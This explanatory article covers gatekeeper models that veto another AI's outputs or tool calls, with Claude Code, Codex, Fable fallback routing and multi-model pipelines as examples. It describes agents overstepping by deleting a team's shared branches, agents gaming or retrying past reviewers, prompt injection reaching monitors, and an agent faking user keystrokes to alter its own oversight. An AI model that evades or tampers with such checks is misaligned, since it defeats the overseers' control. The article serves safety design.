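# Gatekeeper models: giving one AI system final authority over another's outputs

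## What is a gatekeeper model, and what makes its authority final?

A gatekeeper model is an AI system that must approve another AI system's output before that output takes effect. The system being checked, called the primary model, does the task and proposes an answer or an action. If the gatekeeper refuses, the answer never reaches its reader, or the action never happens. Gatekeepers can check the output of chatbots, but they matter most for agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps and can change files, send messages or spend money.

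Coding agents provide the clearest examples. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the gatekeeper in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, using examples from its incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on a server shared by the whole team, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. With a gatekeeper in place, the software holds the delete command and sends it to a second model along with the user's request. The second model rejects the command because the request is too vague to cover an irreversible deletion, so the software does not run it. The primary model receives the refusal with a reason and can look for a safer way to do the job.

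The delete command is a tool call, a model's request to run a command, open a page, send a message or take some other action. A language model produces only text, so ordinary software has to carry out each tool call, and someone can stop the call at that step. The enforcement point is the software that carries out the gatekeeper's verdict. A veto is a verdict that stops an output or action.

Most tool calls don't need the gatekeeper's approval, because the agent works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and which parts of the network its commands can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the primary model in Codex, the company's coding agent, has to ask for approval only when it needs to go outside the sandbox.

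A primary model can propose a harmful action for several reasons. The branch deletion was a case of overeagerness. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what a command will affect, or have goals that its developers did not intend. It can also follow a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in a web page, file or other material the model reads and meant to divert it from its user's task. The remedy in each case is for the gatekeeper to block the action.

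Gatekeepers make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful output or action that the gatekeeper lets through. A false block is an acceptable one that it stops, as when a user had asked for the shared branches to be deleted.

### Advice and authority

A second model that only comments on the first is not a gatekeeper. Suppose a critic model reads the delete command and writes that it looks dangerous, and the software adds this remark to the primary model's input. The primary model might change course, or it might run the command anyway, because the outcome still depends on its own judgement, which has already gone wrong.

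Claude Code has both advisory and authoritative checks. A scanner examines web pages, files and command output as they arrive, and if something looks like a prompt injection, Anthropic's software adds a warning for the primary model to read. That warning is advisory, but the check on risky tool calls has authority because the software does not run a command that the check denies.

The same model with the same instructions could serve as critic or gatekeeper, and it would be right equally often in both roles. The difference is the enforcement point, a piece of code that holds the tool call, requests a verdict, and then releases the call or drops it. This code also needs a rule for when the gatekeeper times out or returns something unreadable. It can fail closed, which means it blocks the call, or fail open, which means it allows the call. If it fails open, the gatekeeper has authority only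 while it is working. Claude Code fails closed, according to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026.

The term "second model" can also mislead, because the gatekeeper may be another copy of the primary model with a different job. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain why OpenAI still keeps the decision in a separate call. The main agent is trained to finish tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. A reviewer that only judges one proposed action has no such task to finish, and its developers can test and improve it separately.

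For agents built on language models, proposals of both kinds date from 2023. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* argued for dividing large tasks among many AI systems, with some drawing up plans, others criticising and comparing them, and others carrying out the chosen plan. The critics advise on which plan to choose. Another proposal from that year, for "internal independent review", gave the reviewer the power to refuse a plan. It concerned agents like AutoGPT, an early program that called a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal. Before such an agent acted on a plan, the program would call a fresh copy of the model that had taken no part in the planning. It would ask this copy scripted questions about how the plan could fail, what its worst side effect was, and how likely that side effect was. If the estimated harm passed a set threshold, the agent would have to revise the plan or ask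 a person.

Part of the case for this was that it would cost little, because developers would want to check whether a plan will work anyway and could check for harm at the same time. The proposal also acknowledged that the text of a plan can contain material that sways the reviewer, and that developers have an ongoing incentive to loosen a reviewer that costs a lot or refuses too often.

### The reference monitor

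Computer security researchers worked out what an enforcement point needs half a century before anyone used one to control a language model. Around 1970, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who wrote their own programs on it. Computers at the time could not keep a determined programmer away from other people's data. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, an idea it traced to Lampson and to Graham and Denning. Whenever a program tries to reach data, another program or a device, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user is allowed to reach.

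Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does this. The system must always invoke it, even for the operating system's own actions. It must be tamper-proof. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test, exhaustively if need be, to show that it is correct. The last condition came from experience with operating systems of the time, which ran to more than 100,000 instructions, mostly with full privileges. A flaw anywhere could undo the security of the whole system, and nobody could check all the code. If one small piece handles security, only that piece has to be correct.

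The simplest way to restrain an agent is to write the rule into its own instructions ("never delete shared branches"). In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited coding agents as if they were operating systems and found that such rules meet none of Anderson's conditions. A separate gatekeeper does better, though unevenly.

Whether the system always invokes the gatekeeper depends on the software around the model, not on the model itself, and this software is easy to get wrong. In experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues found that access checks sat inside individual tools. When the file-editing tool refused to write a file, the same write could still go through the command line. Designers also leave gaps on purpose, to save time and money. Codex sends its reviewer only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and Claude Code allows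 most file reads and project edits without review. The gatekeeper is therefore guaranteed to review only certain kinds of action, and the safety of the rest depends on the sandbox and the designers' list of what to exempt.

A gatekeeper can be made only partly tamper-proof. Ordinary engineering, such as running the gatekeeper on another machine, can keep the primary model away from the gatekeeper's weights, its instructions and the settings that switch it on. But the primary model can still influence the gatekeeper through the text it reads. A conventional reference monitor compares a request with a list, and nothing in the request can change the list. A language model receives its instructions and evidence as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in the evidence as an instruction, and the primary model writes much of that evidence. Li and colleagues raise this objection to the model-based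 permission monitor they examined, which sits outside the agent but judges text that the agent controls. Designers can reduce the amount of such text. Anthropic removes the primary model's explanations and the results of its tool calls before the gatekeeper sees the record, but the gatekeeper still has to see the proposed command, which the primary model also wrote.

A language model cannot meet the condition about size, because it has billions of parameters and nobody can inspect them and show that it will refuse every harmful command. Developers can only measure how often it errs. When Anthropic tested its gatekeeper on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the gatekeeper missed 17% of them. A larger test would estimate that rate more precisely, but it could not show whether the gatekeeper would judge the next command correctly. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues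 (2026) rule out formal security guarantees from such reviewers for this reason, and also because prompt injection can reach them. Trębacz and colleagues, who build such reviewers, also do not expect systems of this class ever to give deterministic guarantees.

Engineers can verify the machinery around a model, or a monitor that contains no model. Saha et al. (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, put a fixed-rule monitor on every tool call and kept language models out of the decision. Sistla and colleagues wrote their policy engine in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. They proved, among other things, that no one can bypass a required policy and that a denied action leaves the engine's security records unchanged. An enforcement point for a gatekeeper model could meet the same standard. The proof would show that the model's verdict is enforced, but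 engineers would still have to measure error rates to learn how often the verdict is right.

By Anderson's standard, then, a language model makes a poor reference monitor, but the branch deletion shows why someone might still use one. The agent was acting with the user's permissions, which evidently extended to the shared branches, so a classical reference monitor would have found the permission and allowed the command. Whether the user wanted the deletion depended on what they had meant by four words, which an access list doesn't record. Sistla and colleagues concede the same limit in their own system: some attacks break no rule about where data may flow and are harmful only in their meaning, and formal rules cannot stop those attacks without also stopping useful work.

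### Reward models, log monitors and people

Several other arrangements also have something judging a model's output, and it is easy to run them together with a gatekeeper.

A reward model scores outputs during training, and the training procedure adjusts the primary model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This can make harmful proposals rarer, but the reward model can't block one once the primary model is in use. A gatekeeper blocks individual outputs without changing the primary model. If developers feed its verdicts back into training, the gatekeeper also serves as a reward model, and the primary model may learn to produce whatever the gatekeeper passes, even if it is unsafe.

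A monitor that reads logs acts too late to prevent harm. It can raise an alarm or lead to a repair, but only after the branches are gone. However, it has more time than a gatekeeper, which has to decide while the work is paused, and it can look at a whole session at once.

A person who approves each step has the same formal power as a gatekeeper, and gatekeepers replaced this arrangement in coding agents. Its weakness is that people can stop paying attention. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, and Anthropic suspects that many of them approve the smaller requests by reflex.

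That suspicion helped turn gatekeepers from an option into a default. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026 as an optional mode. From August 14, Anthropic made its gatekeeper the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and by November its documentation listed the gatekeeper as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

### Who can still overrule the gatekeeper

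A gatekeeper's decision is final for the primary model, but not for the people who use or run the system. In Claude Code, the user can leave the gated mode with a keystroke or run the blocked command by hand. An administrator can switch the gatekeeper off for a whole organisation. The developer, Anthropic, has more control than either, since it writes the default rules and can turn the gatekeeper off from its own servers.

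Their ranking is a little different in Codex. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may refuse it again. An administrator's policy takes precedence over the user's. OpenAI's administrator settings for its own staff require Codex to stay inside the sandbox, so an employee cannot choose the mode with no limits.

All of this assumes that the software can distinguish the user from the primary model. An agent that can type on the user's machine could press the same keys as the user to change the mode. Anthropic's default rules therefore treat keystrokes sent to Claude Code's own window as an attempt by the agent to alter its own oversight, and block them. The gatekeeper model applies that rule, so this part of the gate's protection against tampering depends on the gatekeeper's own judgement.

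## What can a gatekeeper do with an output it rejects?

A gatekeeper that rejects an output can block it, return it to the primary model with a reason, replace it with its own answer, send the request to another model, hand the decision to a person, or end the session. These options are listed roughly in order of how much they affect, from blocking, which affects one output, to ending the session, which affects everything the primary model still had to do.

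Which of these powers the gatekeeper has greatly affects how much harm a false block does. The same mistaken verdict can make an agent try once more, or make its user lose a night of unattended work. The powers make no difference to a miss, because the gatekeeper approved the output and used none of them.

Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how a plain stop works. Its gatekeepers are classifiers, models that sort text into categories, and they check every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they block requests that look like attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and no other model takes over. Software that uses Fable 5 through Anthropic's API (its interface for other programs) receives an empty response with a refusal code and the name of the category. *Classifier fallback and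 billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) points out that resending the same request triggers the block again because the offending text is still in the conversation.

Developers can trigger this block by accident, for instance by asking the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before it answers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises them to change the prompt. They still pay for the refused request. Anthropic charges for refusals in this category and two others to deter large-scale probing of its safeguards, and it chose the categories where it measures few false blocks.

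### Returning the output with a reason

Simply stopping works badly for coding agents, because the blocked step is usually one of many in a task that is otherwise fine. Claude Code and Codex instead return the denial to the primary model, which continues working.

After the gatekeeper vetoes the agent's attempt to delete the shared branches, the primary model still needs a tool result, which would have been the text the command printed. Claude Code returns the denial as that result. The denial includes the gatekeeper's reason and an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith by finding a safer path, rather than trying to get around the block. The model might then delete only the branches on the user's own machine, or ask which branches the user meant. If it makes another risky tool call, the gatekeeper reviews that too.

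OpenAI's Codex gives a stricter instruction. It passes on the reviewer's rationale and tells the primary model not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, indirect execution or circumvention of the policy. The model may continue only with a "materially safer" alternative; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. Codex treats a timeout differently from a denial, telling the primary model that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe.

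The veto is binding, but the accompanying instruction is advisory. An agent that misunderstood its user will probably accept the correction, while one set on its goal could use the stated reason to make its next attempt look more acceptable. Trębacz and colleagues describe OpenAI's monitoring for cases in which Codex tries to game its reviewer.

In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review and seven were denied. The agent found a safer route after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. These figures count correct and mistaken denials together, so they don't show how easily an agent recovers from a false block. Anthropic says a false block leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds an alternative.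 That is plausible when an alternative exists. If the user did want the shared branches deleted, no safer command will do that, and the agent has to ask.

An agent that keeps collecting denials may be stuck, or it may be trying variations until one gets through, and every attempt gives the gatekeeper another chance to make a mistake. Both products therefore have a circuit breaker, a rule that halts the primary model after a set number of denials. Claude Code's breaker trips after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. The Codex breaker trips after three in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn, meaning the work that follows one user message. Any verdict other than a denial resets the Codex count of consecutive denials.

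The larger limits catch an agent whose denials are mixed with approvals, but the two systems count denials differently over a long task. Claude Code counts them across the whole session. In Anthropic's test on its own employees' traffic, the gatekeeper blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls. At that rate, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 denials after about 5,000 calls. Codex stops counting old denials, so they don't add up over a long task. But an agent denied on every tenth review would never trigger Codex's limit, whereas Claude Code would halt it after 200 reviews.

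Users can also challenge a single denial. According to Claude Almanac's *Auto mode*, a third-party reference page, Claude Code lists denied actions and lets the user retry them with manual approval, so the user makes the final decision. In Codex, the user selects a denial from a list of up to ten recent ones and approves one retry of that exact action in the same context. The reviewer also checks the retry. It receives a marker recording the user's approval but still applies its policy, which may forbid some classes of action even when the user approves them.

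An employer might well want that second review, since an employee can approve something dangerous by reflex. But when the reviewer is wrong about such an action, the user can correct it within Codex only by getting the policy changed.

### Substituting the gatekeeper's own answer

A gatekeeper that can identify what is wrong with an answer may also be able to produce a better one, so a designer might let it replace the primary model's answer with its own. But the gatekeeper could then mistakenly replace a good answer with a bad one. A veto can't cause this error because it only withholds answers, and the user will notice when an answer is missing.

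*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) measured how often this happens under different rules about when a gatekeeper may replace a proposal. In each task, the primary model had to choose, from seven options, the one with the best overall result that didn't break a fixed constraint. The gatekeeper saw the same task and the proposed choice, then filled in a form stating whether the proposal broke the constraint, which option it recommended, and the relevant figures for the proposed and recommended options.

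Ali applied two rules to these forms. Under "broad override", the gatekeeper's recommendation became final whenever the software could read it. Under the "evidence gate", the recommendation became final only if the form correctly showed that the proposal broke the constraint and that the replacement satisfied it. Ordinary code checked the figures, and if the check failed, the original proposal stood. Since both rules used the same forms, any difference in the results came from how much authority the gatekeeper had, not from its judgement.

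The gatekeepers were two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Ninety-six tasks involved choosing a policy for seven simulated people with different preferences. The policy had to stay close enough to what one protected person wanted and, within that limit, minimise the total distance from everyone's preferences. Another 96 involved choosing a portfolio of public projects that stayed within a budget, covered enough of a protected group, and brought the greatest public benefit. Ali tested each task with three planted proposals: the correct choice, one that broke the constraint, and a "weak" one that satisfied the constraint but was not the best.

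| Tasks and gatekeeper | Correct proposals spoiled by broad override (of 96) | Weak proposals raised to the best answer by broad override (of 96) | Break-even share of correct proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen | 85 | 2 | 2.3% |
| Policies, Mistral | 85 | 6 | 6.6% |
| Portfolios, Qwen | 57 | 49 | 46.2% |
| Portfolios, Mistral | 39 | 84 | 68.3% |

The evidence gate neither spoiled correct proposals nor improved weak ones, because it allows changes only to proposals that break the constraint. On those proposals, the two rules reached the best answer about equally often, and the evidence gate lost only two of Qwen's repairs on the portfolio tasks.

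The better rule overall depends on how often the primary model is already right. Among proposals that satisfy the constraint, let *p* be the share that are correct. Let *c* be the rate at which broad override spoils correct proposals, and *u* the rate at which it turns weak ones into the best answer. Per proposal, the evidence gate saves *pc* good answers and gives up (1 − *p*)*u* improvements. It does better when *p* is greater than *u*/(*c* + *u*), the break-even share in the table. For Qwen on portfolios, that is 0.510/(0.594 + 0.510), or about 46%.

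This is why neither rule was better in every setting. On the policy tasks, almost all of the gatekeepers' changes made the choice worse, and they seldom found the best answer, so restricting them was better even if the primary model was rarely right. On the portfolio tasks, Mistral was good at improving weak choices. Restricting it there would make sense only if more than two-thirds of the primary model's acceptable choices were already the best ones, or if breaking the constraint was much worse than missing the best answer. But the evidence gate kept more of the final choices within the constraint in all four settings, by 1 to 28.5 percentage points on an equal mix of the three kinds of proposal.

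Ali also had the models make their own proposals on the policy tasks, with a separate call to the same model acting as gatekeeper. Qwen's first choice was correct in eight of 96 cases, and Mistral's in four. Most of their other choices did as much as possible for the protected person, although the tasks only required them to stay within the limit. With broad override, Qwen corrected two choices and spoiled seven of its eight correct ones, while Mistral corrected six and spoiled all four. With the evidence gate, Qwen corrected one and spoiled none, and Mistral's results did not change.

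The form may have been part of the problem, because it always asked for a recommendation, even though the gatekeeper could recommend the original proposal. So Ali repeated 48 of the policy tasks with an explicit choice to retain the proposal, replace it or escalate. Qwen now retained all 48 correct proposals, but also all 48 weak ones and 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral replaced every correct proposal with a worse one, though it also repaired 47 of the 48 violations. Neither model ever escalated. Offering a milder option evidently does not ensure that a gatekeeper will use it, so a designer who wants to protect good answers also has to limit which replacements take effect.

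The rates of damage probably do not carry over to stronger models. Both gatekeepers were small, and they did far better on an easier version of the policy tasks in which only one option satisfied the constraint. There, broad override spoiled eight of 96 correct proposals with Qwen and five with Mistral. The evidence gate also needed figures that a program could check, so it could work for a budget but not for the tone of a letter. But the formula applies to a gatekeeper of any ability, and using it requires measuring how often the gatekeeper makes a good answer worse, which tests of gatekeepers often leave out.

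### Sending the request to another model

A gatekeeper can redirect the request to a different model, so it does not need to produce a good answer itself. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 handle most blocked requests this way, which Anthropic calls fallback. The request goes to a less capable model because the danger comes from Fable's capabilities. For example, an older model's answer to a question about attacking a computer system is less likely to help an attacker do something new.

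Three kinds of request lead to fallback: offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware; much of the biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, including virology, toxicology and drug design; and a narrow set of tasks in developing large language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them across many machines. Anthropic's reason for including the last is commercial, since its terms restrict using its models to develop competing ones. The classifiers are deliberately broad and also catch harmless work. They check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

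When a classifier fires in one of Anthropic's apps, the software reruns the request on an Opus model in the same conversation. At launch that was always Opus 4.8. By November 2026, Opus 4.8 still handled cybersecurity requests, while the newer Opus 5 handled those on biology and language-model development. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back to Fable, which may set off the classifier again if the original request is still there. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation and they can reword the request or send it to the weaker model themselves.

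In the API, fallback is off until the developer turns it on. Developers can accept Anthropic's choice of model for each category or name up to three of their own for the API to try in order. For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends the conversation's requests directly to the model that answered. This avoids attempts that Fable's classifiers would probably block again, but one false block can lower the quality of answers for that hour. If several agents are working together, only the one whose request triggered the classifier changes model.

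A user whose request is wrongly redirected can still get an answer, and knows which model gave it. The answer may be worse, and the substitute model can also refuse because it has its own safety checks. Anthropic sets these redirects according to each model's abilities. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that Opus 5 answers biology questions under safeguards like those of Opus 4.8, while the more capable Opus 5.5 redirects dual-use biology requests to Opus 5.

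OpenAI built a similar redirect for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it launched in February 2026. Automated monitors sent suspicious cybersecurity traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Notices of the switch appeared first in a test version of the command-line program, with other versions to follow. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the checks at first applied to whole accounts, so a wrong verdict could also affect a security researcher's later tasks. Affected users could regain access by verifying their identity. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

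ChatGPT's redirect, by contrast, sent emotional conversations to a model that would take more care. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a question at length before answering. This would happen whichever model the user had selected, for example when the user showed signs of acute distress. OpenAI chose reasoning models because they had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. The router chose a model for each message before any answer existed, so it did not reject a finished output as a gatekeeper usually does.

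By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the router, and some users of GPT-4o, an older model, had noticed and objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that each switch applied to a single message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The technology news site The Decoder noted that the switch was otherwise hard to see, and that the router now covered sensitive and emotional topics in general. Fable's users get a notice without having to ask, so they know when a switch has happened and can object to it.

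A redirect does fairly little harm when the alarm is false, which matters when the thing to detect is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and acknowledged that catching a useful share of unsafe conversations meant accepting some false positives. If a detector caught all of those messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise about 20 false alarms for every true one. Blocking every flagged conversation would cut off many people who were in no danger, as well as people in distress who needed a reply.

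OpenAI also had some evidence that the model receiving the rerouted messages gave better answers. In the same publication, it reported that clinicians who judged answers to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide found 52% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. That comparison supports the choice of model but does not test whether the router picked the right messages.

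On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, and judged that it now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the router began sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead when the user had chosen automatic selection or a model without reasoning. OpenAI removed both GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT itself to notice warning signs and giving it short notes on relevant earlier conversations. It does not mention switching models.

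OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that since August 2026, one model has given Plus and Pro subscribers both quick answers and longer, reasoned ones. Those subscribers no longer have the split between fast and reasoning models that the original router relied on. OpenAI did not announce an end to safety routing in its release notes up to that month, so some form of it may still operate.

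### Escalating to a person, or ending the session

Escalation passes the decision to someone who may know what the user wanted. When Claude Code's circuit breaker trips in an interactive session, the software goes back to prompting the user for approval, and automatic review resumes once the user approves the pending action. An unnecessary escalation only briefly interrupts a user who is at the keyboard, but if the user has gone home, the agent may wait until morning.

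For this reason, both products escalate only cases that the agent cannot resolve. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with its reviewer than under manual approval. In their snapshot, three of the 720 actions reached the user, whereas manual approval would have sent all of them. People are more likely to read three requests properly. The reduction is only worthwhile if the reviewer is right about the 713 actions it approved, because nobody else checks those before they run.

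Sometimes there is nobody to ask, as when developers run Claude Code "headless", as part of an automated process. If the breaker trips then, the software ends the process. The Codex breaker aborts only the current turn and shows a warning. Either way, the work stops, possibly with some changes made and others not.

Ending the session at the first denial would stop many long tasks before they finished. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 250 harmless tool calls has a 63% chance of at least one false block if errors are independent. Under the same assumption, the chance of false blocks on any given run of three calls is about one in 16 million. But errors are probably not independent. A gatekeeper that misunderstands the user's request is likely to reject the second and third attempts for the same reason as the first, so a single misunderstanding can end a headless session.

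## How are pipelines of three models arranged?

Because a gatekeeper can repeat its own mistakes, some developers add a third model, hoping it will notice what the other two missed. "Trifecta" is a loose name for such a setup, which typically has one model that proposes an answer or action, one that criticises it and one that decides whether it takes effect. The software developer Willison, in *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”*, uses the similar phrase differently, to mean three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. Developers can reliably remove that risk only by removing one of the three features.

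Published designs differ in who has the last word, and in some of them ordinary software fills one or more of the roles.

### Critics in series

In the simplest arrangement, each model passes its work to the next. In the example of the agent that tried to delete shared branches, the primary model proposes the command. A critic reads the command and the user's request, and writes that the branches belong to the whole team. The gatekeeper reads all of this and sends its verdict to the enforcement point. If the gatekeeper refuses, the primary model receives the denial and the critic's objection.

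Only the gatekeeper has authority here. The critic may point out something the gatekeeper would have overlooked, but it can also mislead the gatekeeper. If the critic writes that the command looks safe, the gatekeeper may accept that without checking.

Shigemura (2025), in *Recursive Knowledge Synthesis for Multi-LLM Systems*, tried a three-model loop with chatbots from different companies. ChatGPT wrote an answer, Gemini checked its logic, and Copilot audited it for transparency and safety. If the audit score was below 0.7, the answer went through the loop again. About 89% of the 47 trials converged on a stable answer. This is weak evidence that the arrangement catches errors, because the answer can also stabilize when all three models share a mistake. A human supervisor passed every message between the models and assigned the transparency scores. Shigemura also describes running the three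 roles as separate ChatGPT sessions, so it is unclear how much using different companies' models contributed.

A pipeline can also give several critics a veto. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for financial analysis with more than 50 specialised agents, most of them planners, executors or critics. A planner turns the user's request into a plan and writes the criteria the result must meet. Once the user approves the plan, executors write and run the code, and critics check the code, charts and final output against the criteria. A veto from any critic sends the work back to the executors, who try again under the same plan. If the critics keep rejecting the work, the system asks the user for a new plan.

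The planner sets the criteria before the work begins, so a critic can't easily adjust its standard to fit the result. The developers also run the critics and the code-writing agents on models from different companies, hoping that the models will have different blind spots.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues examined 522 sessions with real users. The critics accepted the first attempt in 130 of them and intervened in the other 392. The code and chart critics resolved 344 of those, and the output critic resolved 7 of the remaining 48. Users rejected the results of the other 41, or 7.9% of all sessions. Retries took up 38.6% of the computing cost of the sessions that needed them.

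These figures count every intervention as a caught error. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false blocks, so some of the 392 first attempts may have been fine. They also multiply the critics' individual failure rates, assuming independence, and find that the product matches the observed 7.9%. It would match whether or not the critics' errors were independent, because they measured each rate only on the sessions that earlier critics had left unresolved, which makes the product equal to 41 divided by 522.

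The code and chart critics resolved 88% of the sessions that reached them, but the output critic resolved only 15% of the remaining sessions. This may be because errors that get past one critic are also hard for the next, or because the output critic had a different task.

In a separate test, the system had to find a $40 discrepancy between a set of invoices and an expense report. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, while a single model succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few trials, a gap at least this large would arise about 14% of the time even if the two were equally accurate. When asked to verify its own work in five trials where it had found the right answer, the single model changed to a wrong answer in three. This gives some support to having a separate critic, though five trials are very few.

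### Where the critic's rules come from

In the Team of Rivals, the planner writes a new standard for each task for the critic to apply, but other designs use standing rules.

*A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (Chang, 2025) models a pipeline on the branches of government. The language model that writes the text is the executive. A component called DIKE is the legislature and holds the ethical rules. Another, called ERIS, is the judiciary and challenges DIKE's decisions from other cultural viewpoints.

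DIKE first classifies a text by the emotions and behaviour it expresses, and compares the result with the range that administrators allow. If the text falls outside that range, DIKE suggests changes and debates them with ERIS, in rounds that start out highly contentious and become steadily more conciliatory. The system then rewrites the text to match what the two have agreed. In one example, DIKE flagged a sentence about men greeting each other with a kiss on both cheeks. ERIS responded that the user was in France, where this is a normal greeting, and the system approved the sentence with a note about the custom.

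The comparison with government is loose, since DIKE both holds the rules and applies them. The design also usually leads to a rewrite, not a veto, so it risks spoiling good answers in the way Ali measured. The evidence for the design concerns language more than safety. *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment*, Chang's poster at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, reports tests on a collection of 9,700 love letters, with 5% of cases escalated to people, but no test of blocking harmful actions.

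Users can also choose rules themselves. In *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025) built a "superego" agent that checks another agent's plans before they run. It first blocks any plan that breaks a fixed set of ethical rules that apply to every user. It then checks the remaining plans against "constitutions" the user has selected, such as a vegan lifestyle or Jewish dietary law, each with a strictness from 1 to 5. The superego blocks plans that break a rule at the highest strictness, suggests alternatives for lesser violations, and asks the user if the rules conflict.

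This basic version has two models. A fuller version puts two screeners before the primary model and an evaluator after it. One screener rejects harmful requests, the other adds the user's preferences, and the evaluator monitors the output.

Watson and colleagues tested the superego on HarmBench and AgentHarm, two public collections of harmful requests. It reduced harm scores by up to 98.3%, and with Claude Sonnet 4 it refused all of AgentHarm's harmful requests. But the fixed ethical rules were the main constitution in these tests, so the results are little evidence of how well it enforces a user's own choices.

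An informal trial also exposed a weakness in letting users supply their own rules. Watson and colleagues planted an instruction in a constitution to override requests on a certain topic and have the agent write a poem about trees instead. The superego complied at first and began refusing only after users had repeatedly triggered the instruction. The developers want users to share constitutions through an online marketplace, where someone could plant a more harmful instruction.

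*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, which checks an agent's action against three authorities in parallel. The first checks whether the agent has permission for the action. The second applies rules that the agent's owner has written and signed. The third uses a declaration from the website or service about what the action does, including whether it can be reversed. Each authority returns permit, review or deny, and AgentBound applies the strictest result.

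Suppose an agent tries to launch an advertising campaign. Its permissions allow this, but the owner's rules require a review, so a person has to approve the launch. If the agent lacked permission, that person's approval would not allow the launch, because no authority can overturn another's denial.

The three authorities are policy checks in ordinary software, not language models, so the same action under the same rules always gets the same verdict. Kaul and colleagues have defined a benchmark for the system but have not yet published results.

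### How to combine three verdicts

AgentBound's rule that any reviewer may veto an action also works for three gatekeeper models. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful actions and falsely blocks 2% of acceptable ones, and their errors are independent. All three then miss a harmful action only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But the false-block rate rises to 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%, because all three must approve an acceptable action.

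Under a majority vote, a harmful action gets through if at least two reviewers miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. The same calculation for false blocks gives 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12%. A majority vote therefore produces fewer misses and fewer false blocks than a single reviewer. Letting any reviewer veto an action reduces misses much further, but produces nearly three times as many false blocks as a single reviewer.

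When harmful actions are rare, giving every reviewer a veto adds many false blocks for each extra harmful action it stops. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 tool calls are harmful, a majority vote causes about 12 false blocks and lets through 0.28 harmful actions on average. Giving every reviewer a veto causes about 590 false blocks and lets through 0.01 harmful actions, which works out to about 2,100 more false blocks for each extra harmful action stopped. This might be worthwhile for an agent that can wipe a company's database, especially if the agent usually recovers from a false block by finding another route. It would not be worthwhile if each false block ended the session.

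Designers can also require some other number of approvals. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, had six copies of a checker vote on each answer. If fewer than four approved, the primary model wrote a new answer and the checkers voted again. They tested this with small, older OpenAI models. On a maths problem where the user insisted on a wrong solution, the share of wrong answers fell from 62% to 15.6%. In another test, a customer-service chatbot had to keep a password secret from a user trying to trick it. The leak rate fell from 22% to 3.2%, and only one of the 137 rejected answers was acceptable.

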